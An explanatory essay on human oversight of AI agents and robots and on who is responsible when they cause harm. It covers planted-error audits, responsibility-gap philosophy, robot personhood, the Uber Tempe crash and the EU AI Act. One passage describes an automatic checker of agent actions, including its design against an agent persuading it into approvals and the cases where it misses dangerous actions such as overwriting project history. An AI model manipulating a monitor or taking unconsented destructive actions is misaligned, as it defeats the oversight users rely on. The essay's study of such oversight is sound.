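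For a sampled order, the buyer could also write down a quantity before seeing the agent's figure. Green and Sterz et al. both cite evidence that people can make better decisions when they have to think about a case first. But people like such systems less, and doing the work twice uses up the time the agent was meant to save, so it would be a poor rule for all 1,000 orders.

Planted errors are the only remedy in the table that directly measures the supervisor. Airports already do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. A useful estimate requires many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 3 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from 3% to 38%, while catching 30 out of 200 narrows the range to about 11% to 21%.

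Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Fake errors are less likely to undermine trust if they appear only in the review window, never take effect, and are explained as soon as the reviewer has answered. This is easy to arrange for purchase orders but much harder for a moving robot. Technicians who may have to drive a robot by hand would learn more from a simulator, or from the short period of manual control in each shift that Bainbridge suggested.

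Bainbridge found that attention to a quiet screen lasts about half an hour, but that an operator may need 15 to 30 minutes to understand what is going on. If staff rotate every half hour and each watch needs 15 minutes of preparation, the hospital pays for 50% more hours. Rotation also cannot make reviewers better than they are when fresh, and the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

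An automatic checker addresses the problem of attention most directly, and Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that only an automatic alarm could watch for rare faults. Anthropic's checker has another advantage over a human reviewer because it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic withheld so that the agent could not talk the checker into approving something. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it refers the matter to the user.

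In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some proposed changes, for example, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows for certain whether they meant to allow that, so it would be sensible for the checker to screen every action for danger and refer the few it finds dangerous to the user for confirmation.

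*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes. In the hospital, the buyer could approve the monthly plan and personally decide any order that affects a critical drug, while a checker screens the rest and the buyer examines 50 of them closely. Someone also has to test the checker. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working, since an operator who relies on it will assume silence means all is well. The hospital can test the checker with the same planted errors it uses on the buyer, and repeat the test whenever the checker's software changes.

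## Why people and organisations remain responsible

A machine may hurt someone in a way nobody predicted, even after an organisation has tested it, limited what it can do and arranged to check its work. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) gives the example of a well-run care home whose robots help elderly residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and each robot adjusts its pressure and speed to the person it is lifting. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running in the garden. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

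Porter thinks most people will feel that humans must be responsible for this. It is harder to explain which humans, and on what grounds.

### The argument in five steps

The case for human responsibility usually goes like this:

1. A party can be responsible for its conduct only if it can answer for that conduct and bear the consequences.
2. Machines cannot do this, or no institution can make them do it.
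3. People chose to build the machine, to use it and to set its limits.
4. Choosing to rely on a machine while knowing that it might go wrong is itself an act to answer for.
5. Those people, and the organisations they act for, therefore answer for what follows.

Being responsible for one's actions takes more than following rules. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) distinguishes several kinds of agency. A driverless car pursues a goal, obeys traffic rules and defers to people who can stop or update it, much as a small child rakes leaves under a parent's supervision. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its actions and defend or change them. Nyholm argues that a car cannot do this.

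Language models have made that part of step 2 less obvious. If a buyer asks an AI purchasing agent why it ordered 10,000 boxes of gloves, it will give reasons, and it may accept criticism and cancel the order. But those reasons may not be what produced the order, and it may repeat the mistake tomorrow. The part about consequences is better supported, because an agent that owns nothing cannot pay a fine, and nobody has shown that switching it off punishes it.

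Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine is not responsible, so possibly nobody is, as when lightning strikes a house. Steps 3 and 4 add people to the argument. Step 5 goes further than step 4, because answering for the decision to use a lifting robot is not obviously the same as answering for what happens to Tom's shoulders. "Answer for" can also mean explaining, paying or accepting blame. Most of the philosophical dispute is about how much of this step 5 can establish.

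### Roboticists and a pope on human responsibility

In September 2010, two UK research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to draw up principles for robotics. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published the principles in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). They rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws partly because those laws tell robots how to behave, whereas real laws have to address the people who design and use robots. Their second rule begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". The fifth requires that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

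To make that possible, they suggested a register like the one the UK keeps for cars. It would give anyone hurt by a robot a starting point for establishing liability, though the designer and the user might still share it. They knew that robots can learn, and that users can make them do things their designers did not foresee. They still concluded that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more humans are always responsible, both legally and morally. They reasoned that robots are simply tools, but this does little to establish who is responsible for a tool that changes its own behaviour.

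Boddington (2016) also argued in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that if humans are responsible and robots are not, using a robot replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is not responsible. When a carer lifts Tom, the carer can see him wince and can answer for it afterwards. If a robot replaces the carer, that person is no longer there, even if humans are declared responsible.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues take the same side in their roadmap, which came out of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They write that responsible robotics is "really about human responsibility", and they define accountability in a way an auditor could check, as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors, from design and manufacture through preparation, updates and operation to maintenance. For Tom's robot, records that made this possible would identify who set the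 maximum pulling force, who decided that it should go on adapting in use, and who last changed its software. They leave some theoretical problems open, including how a robot's agency relates to causal, legal and moral responsibility.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving those who suffer harm to face a faceless entity. He called for independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies. He supports step 2 for a different reason from Nyholm's, which is that machines have no experiences and do not know from the inside what responsibility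 means. A machine that could argue its own case perfectly would therefore still not qualify.

### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

The main objection got its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. A machine's operating manual puts this rule into practice by specifying what the machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

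No manual can tell users how a machine will behave if it goes on learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the child's parents had no reason to expect it. The gallop is also hard to call a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Programmers who wrote every instruction themselves could find the faulty line and fix it, but the creator of a neural network can only test it from the outside, and the test results go out of date if the network learns in use.

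Matthias also rules out two easy solutions. The first is to put a human expert in charge of each machine, but an expert cannot supervise a machine that has better information or acts too fast. Later evidence on supervisors mostly supports him. The second is to do without such machines, which he thinks society will not accept because simpler programs cannot do the same tasks. People must then either blame someone who had too little control or accept that nobody is responsible.

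Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers cannot fully control or predict what the weapon will do, the commander's orders do not determine which target it picks, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

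The objection is hardest to answer when everyone has been careful. If the developer of the lifting robot had skipped its tests, or the care home had ignored the instructions, that would be ordinary negligence. But if everyone did all that anyone could reasonably ask, blaming one of them because somebody has to be guilty would make them a scapegoat.

In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that makers can at least predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but he dismisses it because a statistic does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. This seems too quick. Suppose the developer recorded 30,000 trial lifts without an injury. By the 3/n rule, the injury rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. If the home's robots make 100 lifts a day, that could mean an injury every 100 days. Nobody could have predicted the lawnmower, but both the developer and the home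 could have known that their evidence did not rule out an injury of this kind.

Step 4 relies on this knowledge. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) similarly argues that if a gap appears, the cause will be human decisions to deploy machines without knowing how they will behave, not the complexity of the technology. That is a good answer to the claim that people have nothing to answer for, but it does not show that they deserve blame, because people can accept a risk for good reasons and still be unlucky.

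### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only one of at least four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The examples in the last column apply their distinctions to the care home.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the care home |
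|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions and reasons | The carer cannot tell Tom why the robot pulled so hard |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | A council chose the robot using a private firm's secret scoring system |
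| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | No engineer thought it was their job to test the robot in a noisy room |

Closing one gap can leave another open. A complete record of the robot's sensor readings might explain the pull without showing that anyone was guilty. An insurer might pay Tom without ever finding out what happened.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that learning machines did not create the problem. In a large bureaucracy or company, so many people contribute to a decision that each can have an excuse, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI makes this worse by adding parties and making the process harder to explain. A driverless car may depend on a manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from other people's driving, a standards agency and a licensing authority, as well as whoever is in it.

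Gaps in culpability matter for three reasons. People who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Victims may also be left with anger that has no fair target, which tempts people to find a scapegoat. A legal system can provide incentives and compensation without finding anyone guilty, so only the third reason is about blame itself.

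### Testing the replies on Tom's injury

One group of critics rejects Matthias's demand for control. Mudry, Degallier and Billard report in *On the influence of symbols and myths in the responsibility ascription problem* that the philosophers Marino and Tamburrini replied that the robot's makers chose to give it independence and so cannot disown the results, and compared the makers to the parents of young children. Mudry and colleagues add that when a dog hurts someone, people ask only whether its owner is responsible, not whether the dog is.

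These comparisons show that societies already cope with things that nobody fully controls, but they are more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who is to blame. A dog's owner may have to pay for a first bite that nobody could have expected, but few people would call the owner wicked. Marino and Tamburrini themselves limit the alleged gap to moral responsibility, and fill it with legal rules.

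Porter also tries to answer the moral question, by treating the decision to delegate as the link between people and harm. In this account, responsibility has two stages. The first is attributability, meaning that the harm counts as someone's in a way that makes it appropriate to judge them for it. The harm is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, even though they had no control or knowledge at the moment of the injury. These are the people who delegate on the spot and those who designed, limited and approved the machine for that purpose. In Tom's case, they would include staff at the home as well as engineers and managers at the developer.

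The second stage is to decide whether people are to blame, as they clearly are if they were negligent. Under Porter's stricter standard, they are also to blame if they weighed only the size and likelihood of the risk, ignoring the moral values at stake, and the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk. Suppose carers lifting by hand hurt a resident once in every 2,000 lifts. A robot that hurts one at most once in 10,000 lifts is at least five times safer, and it spares the staff exhausting work. If the developer and the home also considered what residents wanted and how much they could refuse, they would seem not to be to blame under Porter's standard.

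That verdict is right, but it leaves the gap in blame open in Tom's case. The comparison with human deputies also fails, because a robot takes none of the blame. A care home that hires a well-trained carer may still be answerable for an injury, but if the carer was rough, the carer takes much of the blame. With a robot, either the home and the developer bear more blame than they would for a human deputy, or some of it disappears.

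Nyholm sees the robot as a collaborator working under human authority. In one of his examples, an adult gets a child to help rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. To decide who is most responsible for a robot, Nyholm would ask who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. In Tom's case, the home chose the goal of helping him to stand, while the developer determined how the robot would adapt. A carer was able to stop the robot, but the pull was over before anyone could react. The answers therefore point mainly to the developer.

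They don't settle whether the developer did anything wrong. The adult in the bank intended a crime, whereas the developer intended to help Tom out of a chair. Nyholm also argues that someone who uses a device they know to be dangerous and unpredictable is responsible for the harm it does. But the people in Tom's case had good reason to think their robot was safer than the alternative. Nyholm accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people could no longer control, stop or update advanced robots. His account is most useful for identifying whom to question.

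Armies have a more exact rule for answering for others, called command responsibility. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Applied literally, the doctrine does not cover Tom's injury, because the robot has no intentions and so committed no crime. Even as an analogy, it would excuse the manager, who had no way of knowing. But if the manager left the robots running and another resident was hurt in the same way the following week, the manager would be to blame. The doctrine is therefore useful for enforcing a duty to learn from accidents, but not for deciding who is responsible for the first one.

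Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole arrangement of people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly judge them for its effects.

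The lifting robot failed the tracking condition because it kept pulling when it was hurting Tom, which was a reason for everyone involved to want it to stop. The home may have failed the tracing condition too, because the manager knew that the robot adapted to its users, but perhaps not how far its behaviour could drift. This diagnosis is more useful to the engineers than to Tom. The engineers could limit the force mechanically, make the robot let go when an arm resists, and ensure that someone trained to understand its limits approves it for each resident. If they had a duty to do this earlier, they are to blame for failing to. If nobody could have known that it was necessary, the standard explains how control was lost without implying that anyone is to blame.

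Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend meaningful human control because it can address several responsibility gaps at once, and because they think neither better software nor new liability rules are enough. That seems right for gaps that designers can still prevent, but meaningful human control cannot supply an understanding after an accident that nobody had beforehand.

The last reply is to ask someone to take responsibility whether or not they are at fault. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Technology and Society cites a similar proposal for software agents, in which the owner takes responsibility for everything an agent might do on their behalf. Tomašev and colleagues applied the same idea to chains of agents in their proposal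 for "liability firebreaks".

Companies can also take responsibility after the event. Nyholm contrasts two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, the company said it clearly bore some responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry and the Tesla's driver died, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their sensors or software.

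If the developer had promised to answer for any injury, Tom would have someone to pay him, apologise and tell him what the company had changed, which is most of what injured people want. But a promise can't create guilt. If a manager agrees to take the blame for whatever the robots do, others may treat the manager as guilty, but the manager has done nothing worse than before. It also matters who makes the promise. A promise from a company with insurance is valuable, but if an employer makes a junior carer sign one, the loss only moves to someone who could not refuse.

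Each reply does something different for Tom, assuming that everyone took reasonable care.

| Reply | Does it secure compensation? | Does it secure blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation (Porter) | No, but it identifies who owes Tom an answer | Only if the decision to use the robot was careless or unjustified |
| Supervised collaborator (Nyholm) | No | No, though it shows whose conduct to examine |
| Command responsibility | No | Not for the first injury, but for later ones that the manager should have prevented |
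| Meaningful human control | No | No, unless someone neglected a duty to ensure it |
| Taking responsibility without fault | Yes, if the promise is binding and the promiser can pay | No |

None of these replies shows that anyone is to blame when unforeseen harm follows a careful and justified decision. This is a problem for them only if somebody deserves blame, and in Tom's case it is hard to see who does.

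The table also supports separating payment from fault. Suppose 100 care homes use the same robot with equal care, and one has an accident that costs £50,000. If blame depends on conduct, all 100 homes deserve the same amount of blame, which may be none. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for dealing with this kind of luck among users of driverless cars. Everyone who creates the risk would share its cost through insurance or a tax. Under such a scheme, each care home would pay £500, so Tom would be paid in full without ruining the unlucky home.

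Nyholm points out that insurance might not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody is a suitable target. An explanation, an apology and a repaired robot might reduce the desire to punish. A court should not satisfy that desire by punishing someone who took proper care.

Even a clear rule about who must pay does little if that party can ignore it. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap would mean tackling companies like Google and Apple and the rich who can afford to break rules. This raises the concern that nobody may be able to hold the makers to account, whereas his 2004 paper was concerned that blaming them might be unfair.

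### Could gaps be harmless, or even welcome?

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller reply to Sparrow that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly. If engineers build a bridge to a standard that society has rightly accepted, and an exceptional flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, and that may be acceptable. The same could be true when a robot causes harm despite meeting a fair safety standard. People would still be responsible for setting the standard and for meeting it.

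Peter Königs, who is also sceptical, argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that those who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when such gaps occur or shown why they would be so bad. This fits Tom's case, since accidents without a culprit happened in care homes long before robots arrived, and they do not usually make people doubt the whole practice of holding one another responsible.

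Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call such views "deflationism" and think these views understate what is new. They have a point about scale, because a developer can send the same learned behaviour to 10,000 robots overnight, whereas one carer's unforeseeable mistake harms one resident. Companies that choose opaque systems can also more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but this is partly a result of their own choice if they could have used a simpler robot whose behaviour their engineers understood. Königs and the others are probably right that blameless accidents are tolerable when they are rare and someone compensates the victims. Their argument is less convincing when a company can expect such accidents and has little reason to prevent them.

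Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed and have equally strong claims to it. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, and others may blame them, even though they did nothing wrong. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare them some of that guilt and blame. Danaher counts this relief as a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of delegating, but he doesn't claim that delegating is always right.

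This humane argument is strongest when the options really are equal, but a lottery would relieve the doctor just as well. If the machine does more than draw lots, somebody has to decide which facts about the patients it should weigh, so a person is still choosing, only earlier. Using a machine can also hide the cause of the tragedy. If managers had closed two of the ten beds to save money, they would still deserve blame, even if the doctors did not.

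### Making the machine a legal person

Another way to fill the gap is to give the law a new party to hold responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, that asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Earlier, *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) had explored a similar idea, proposing five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines that would apply whether or not they have minds.

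A legal system could make a robot a legal person even if the robot has no feelings, as it already does with companies. Joanna Bryson, who helped to draft the UK principles, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept this in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). But they argue that it should not, because people could use the robot to shield themselves from liability. Bryson had already warned in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that companies and governments might set robots up as the responsible party.

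Suppose the lifting robot is a legal person with £10,000 in its own account, and Tom's injury costs £50,000. Tom receives a fifth of what he is owed. The developer and the home, which chose how much to put in the account, owe him nothing further. Creditors of organisations that are legal persons have met the same problem. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, and English courts would not let its creditors recover the debts from the member states.

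Parliament could require each robot to carry enough insurance to pay Tom in full, but the policy would protect him equally well if it belonged to the home. The resolution proposed such compulsory insurance, along with a compensation fund. Unlike a company, a robot also has no directors whom a court can question and no shareholders who lose money. A court could hold the people behind the robot responsible instead, but then treating the robot as a legal person would only add a delay.

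The best case for personhood may concern software agents whose owners cannot be found. If such an agent broke a contract, personhood would let its victims claim against money held in its name. But a rule that no agent may trade without a registered owner or a deposit would achieve the same thing. The European Parliament moved away from the idea, stating in its 2020 proposals on civil liability that AI systems have no legal personality. Leo's 2026 warning about a faceless entity is close to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection, though he also has religious and philosophical reasons for denying that a machine could be a person.

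### If machines could answer for themselves

Porter thinks that only humans are responsible given present technology, but that this could change. A future machine might adapt within a community until it behaved with real concern for others. Porter would then give it a minimal share of moral responsibility, as people sometimes do with a human deputy who cannot take full responsibility.

That would refute step 2 of the argument but not steps 3 and 4, which concern what people did and knew. A hospital that employs a nurse is still responsible for hiring, training and supervising that nurse, and it usually pays for the nurse's mistakes, even though the nurse is as capable as anyone of answering for them. The argument would still show that people are responsible, but not that they alone are, since a robot that understood an instruction, had a good reason to refuse it and carried it out anyway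 could bear some of the blame.

For the robot to bear consequences as well, it would need to have something of its own to lose and remain the same individual long enough to lose it. Both conditions are hard for software to meet. If a developer copies the program into 1,000 robots, it is unclear whether all 1,000 should be punished or only the one that hurt Tom. If the developer restores yesterday's backup, the version that did the harm may no longer exist. And if engineers did manage to build a machine that could suffer from punishment, building it to take the blame for them would be a serious wrong, and they would be responsible for it.

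## Dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and operators

Responsibility for most accidents is hard to assign because several parties made mistakes and each can point to somebody else's, unlike Tom's injury, where everyone had taken proper care. Suppose the robot arm in the hospital's supply warehouse breaks a packer's wrist. Four parties might have prevented it: the developer that built the arm, the integrator that installed it and set its safety zones, the hospital that deploys it, and a supervisor who watches three such arms from a desk.

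### Four questions for each failure

One way to divide responsibility for an accident is to list everything that went wrong and ask four questions about each item: who could foresee it, who could prevent it, who had the time and information to act, and who gained. This works better than asking who caused the accident, which encourages each party to blame another. Araiza-Illan and colleagues divide a robot's life into five phases, and checking each phase helps to make the list complete.

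In this example, the integrator set the stopping zone at 1.04 metres, the minimum for an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. An investigator then finds five failures.

| Phase | Failure | Who could foresee it? | Who could prevent it? | Who had time and information? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | The arm has no sensor for brake wear | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, through lower costs |
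| Preparation | The zone has no margin for wear | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Hospital, through saved floor space |
| Update | Speed rises to 1.2 metres per second and nobody rechecks the zone | Developer | Developer, hospital | Developer; the hospital only if the notice mentioned speed | Hospital, through faster work |
| Operation | The arm stops late twice that morning and work continues | Hospital | Supervisor, hospital | Supervisor had time but no training in what a late stop means | Hospital |
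| Maintenance | The brake service is two months overdue | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, by keeping the line open |

What a party "could foresee" has to include what it should have found out. Otherwise a developer that never tested its brakes would bear less responsibility than one that tested them and discovered the wear. The third question is needed because some people would be held responsible unfairly under the second alone. The supervisor, for example, could have pressed stop, but nobody had explained that a late stop was a sign of failing brakes. If the hospital had covered this in training, the supervisor would deserve a larger share of the responsibility.

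Gain differs from the other three because profiting from a robot is not a fault. It can help the investigator explain why a failure lasted so long, and it is a reason to make the party that benefits from a risk pay for it. In this case, the hospital saved money by postponing the service, while the supervisor earned the same wage either way.

The answers give only a ranking, and the separation formula shows why the physics can't provide percentages either. The faster arm, with good brakes, would have needed a zone 18 centimetres wider. The original arm with worn brakes, which take 0.5 seconds to stop it, would have needed 42 centimetres more. The faster arm with worn brakes would have needed 71 centimetres more, because worn brakes take even longer to stop it at the higher speed. That is 11 centimetres more than the two separate increases added together, and no measurement can assign those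 11 centimetres to the update or to the missed service. Even an agreed split of the distance would measure only causes, and a developer that knew the update would make existing zones too small, and said nothing, deserves more blame than its 18 centimetres suggest.

Hindsight is the main danger in using the method, since almost any failure looks foreseeable once someone has been hurt. An investigator should therefore rely on records made before the accident. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend that an independent organisation check a robot before release, test it in abnormal conditions and keep the data from those tests. They also want the parties to agree in advance who may change the hardware or software, including whether third parties and users may. With such records, the investigator could see whether the developer had measured brake wear and whether the hospital had agreed to recheck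 the zone after each update.

### Moral crumple zones

When nobody separates the failures like this, people tend to blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on their errors.

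The warehouse supervisor's name is on the shift log, and the stop button is on their desk. The developer decided to leave out a sensor three years earlier, in another country. The hospital's managers could honestly blame the supervisor, because the supervisor's failure is the one they can see.

Many management guides recommend that every AI agent have a named human owner, which could make this problem worse. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that the owner may be an employee who did not design the system, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. It describes interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that it occurs outside cockpits and control rooms.

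A named owner is still useful, since someone has to know what the agent is allowed to do and respond when it goes wrong. But naming an owner becomes unfair when it also determines who is to blame. A hospital that names a junior buyer as the owner of its AI purchasing agent should let that buyer switch it off without asking anyone, and should expect this to happen sometimes.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

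At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision. The table combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with accounts of its findings in Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

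| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg. It then changes its label for her several times and discards her track each time |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer round her, treating her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, with the car at about 40 miles an hour |
| 1.0 | Vasquez looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The system alerts Vasquez that it has begun a controlled slowdown |
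| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left, at 39 miles an hour |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time, from about 113 metres away. A driver who took 2 seconds to react and braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 69 metres. But each time the software relabelled her, it discarded her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber's engineers had also designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, even to make the crash less severe. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 10 miles an hour instead of 39. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer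 of protection that Uber did not fully replace.

Uber instead left the operator to handle the emergency. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

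The NTSB does not assign blame when it determines probable cause, and federal law bars the use of its reports in claims for damages. Vasquez was the only party named by the NTSB to face criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Police said that she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car.

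The four questions support part of each argument. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, so Vasquez could have prevented the death. She is therefore a less innocent crumple zone than someone who had no real chance to act. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people cannot watch a reliable machine for long. Uber could have foreseen the lapse. It had five months after removing the second operator to notice the danger, while Vasquez had five seconds, and one operator costs less than two. It seems right that Vasquez was held responsible for looking away, but wrong that she was the only one prosecuted.

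After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Punishing the operator could not have produced either change.

### Experiments on blame

Prosecutors, jurors and managers bring their own intuitions about blame, which psychologists have tried to measure. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both did, as in the Tempe crash, people blamed the driver more than the machine. If jurors share this tendency, they may underrate a defect in the machine when the driver also erred, and a company's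 lawyers will draw attention to the driver in those cases.

The tendency does not always favour the machine. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du found that people judged a crash more severely when the automation caused it than when a person caused one with the same consequences, and blamed the automation and its creators more. Both results come from short written scenarios, so they may not predict how jurors judge after hearing weeks of evidence.

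In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible supervisors feel. They asked 274 people recruited online to watch ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or to reject them all. Depending on the group, six, four, two or one of the actions were available, and software greyed out any others as unsafe. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

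Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were also much the same in every group, so participants with one option felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible. They could still have rejected the action on offer, but did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues treat rejection as a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone.

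The one-option group also made better and faster decisions. Leaving two or four options brought no significant improvement over six. The software therefore improved performance only when it took away the real choice and the feeling of responsibility that came with it. A hospital could let the software decide if it wants a supervisor for accuracy, but it has to leave the supervisor a second workable option if it wants someone who can answer for the decision.

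The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and Faas and colleagues did not ask about the company that used the drone. They also measured only the participants' own sense of responsibility. A supervisor who approved the only available option may feel little responsibility even though others assign them a lot, as happens in a moral crumple zone.

### What the law required in December 2026

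Some laws try to prevent this by fixing duties before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The provider is therefore responsible if a stop button is missing, while the deployer is responsible if the button works but the person overseeing the system is untrained. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI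 in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts.

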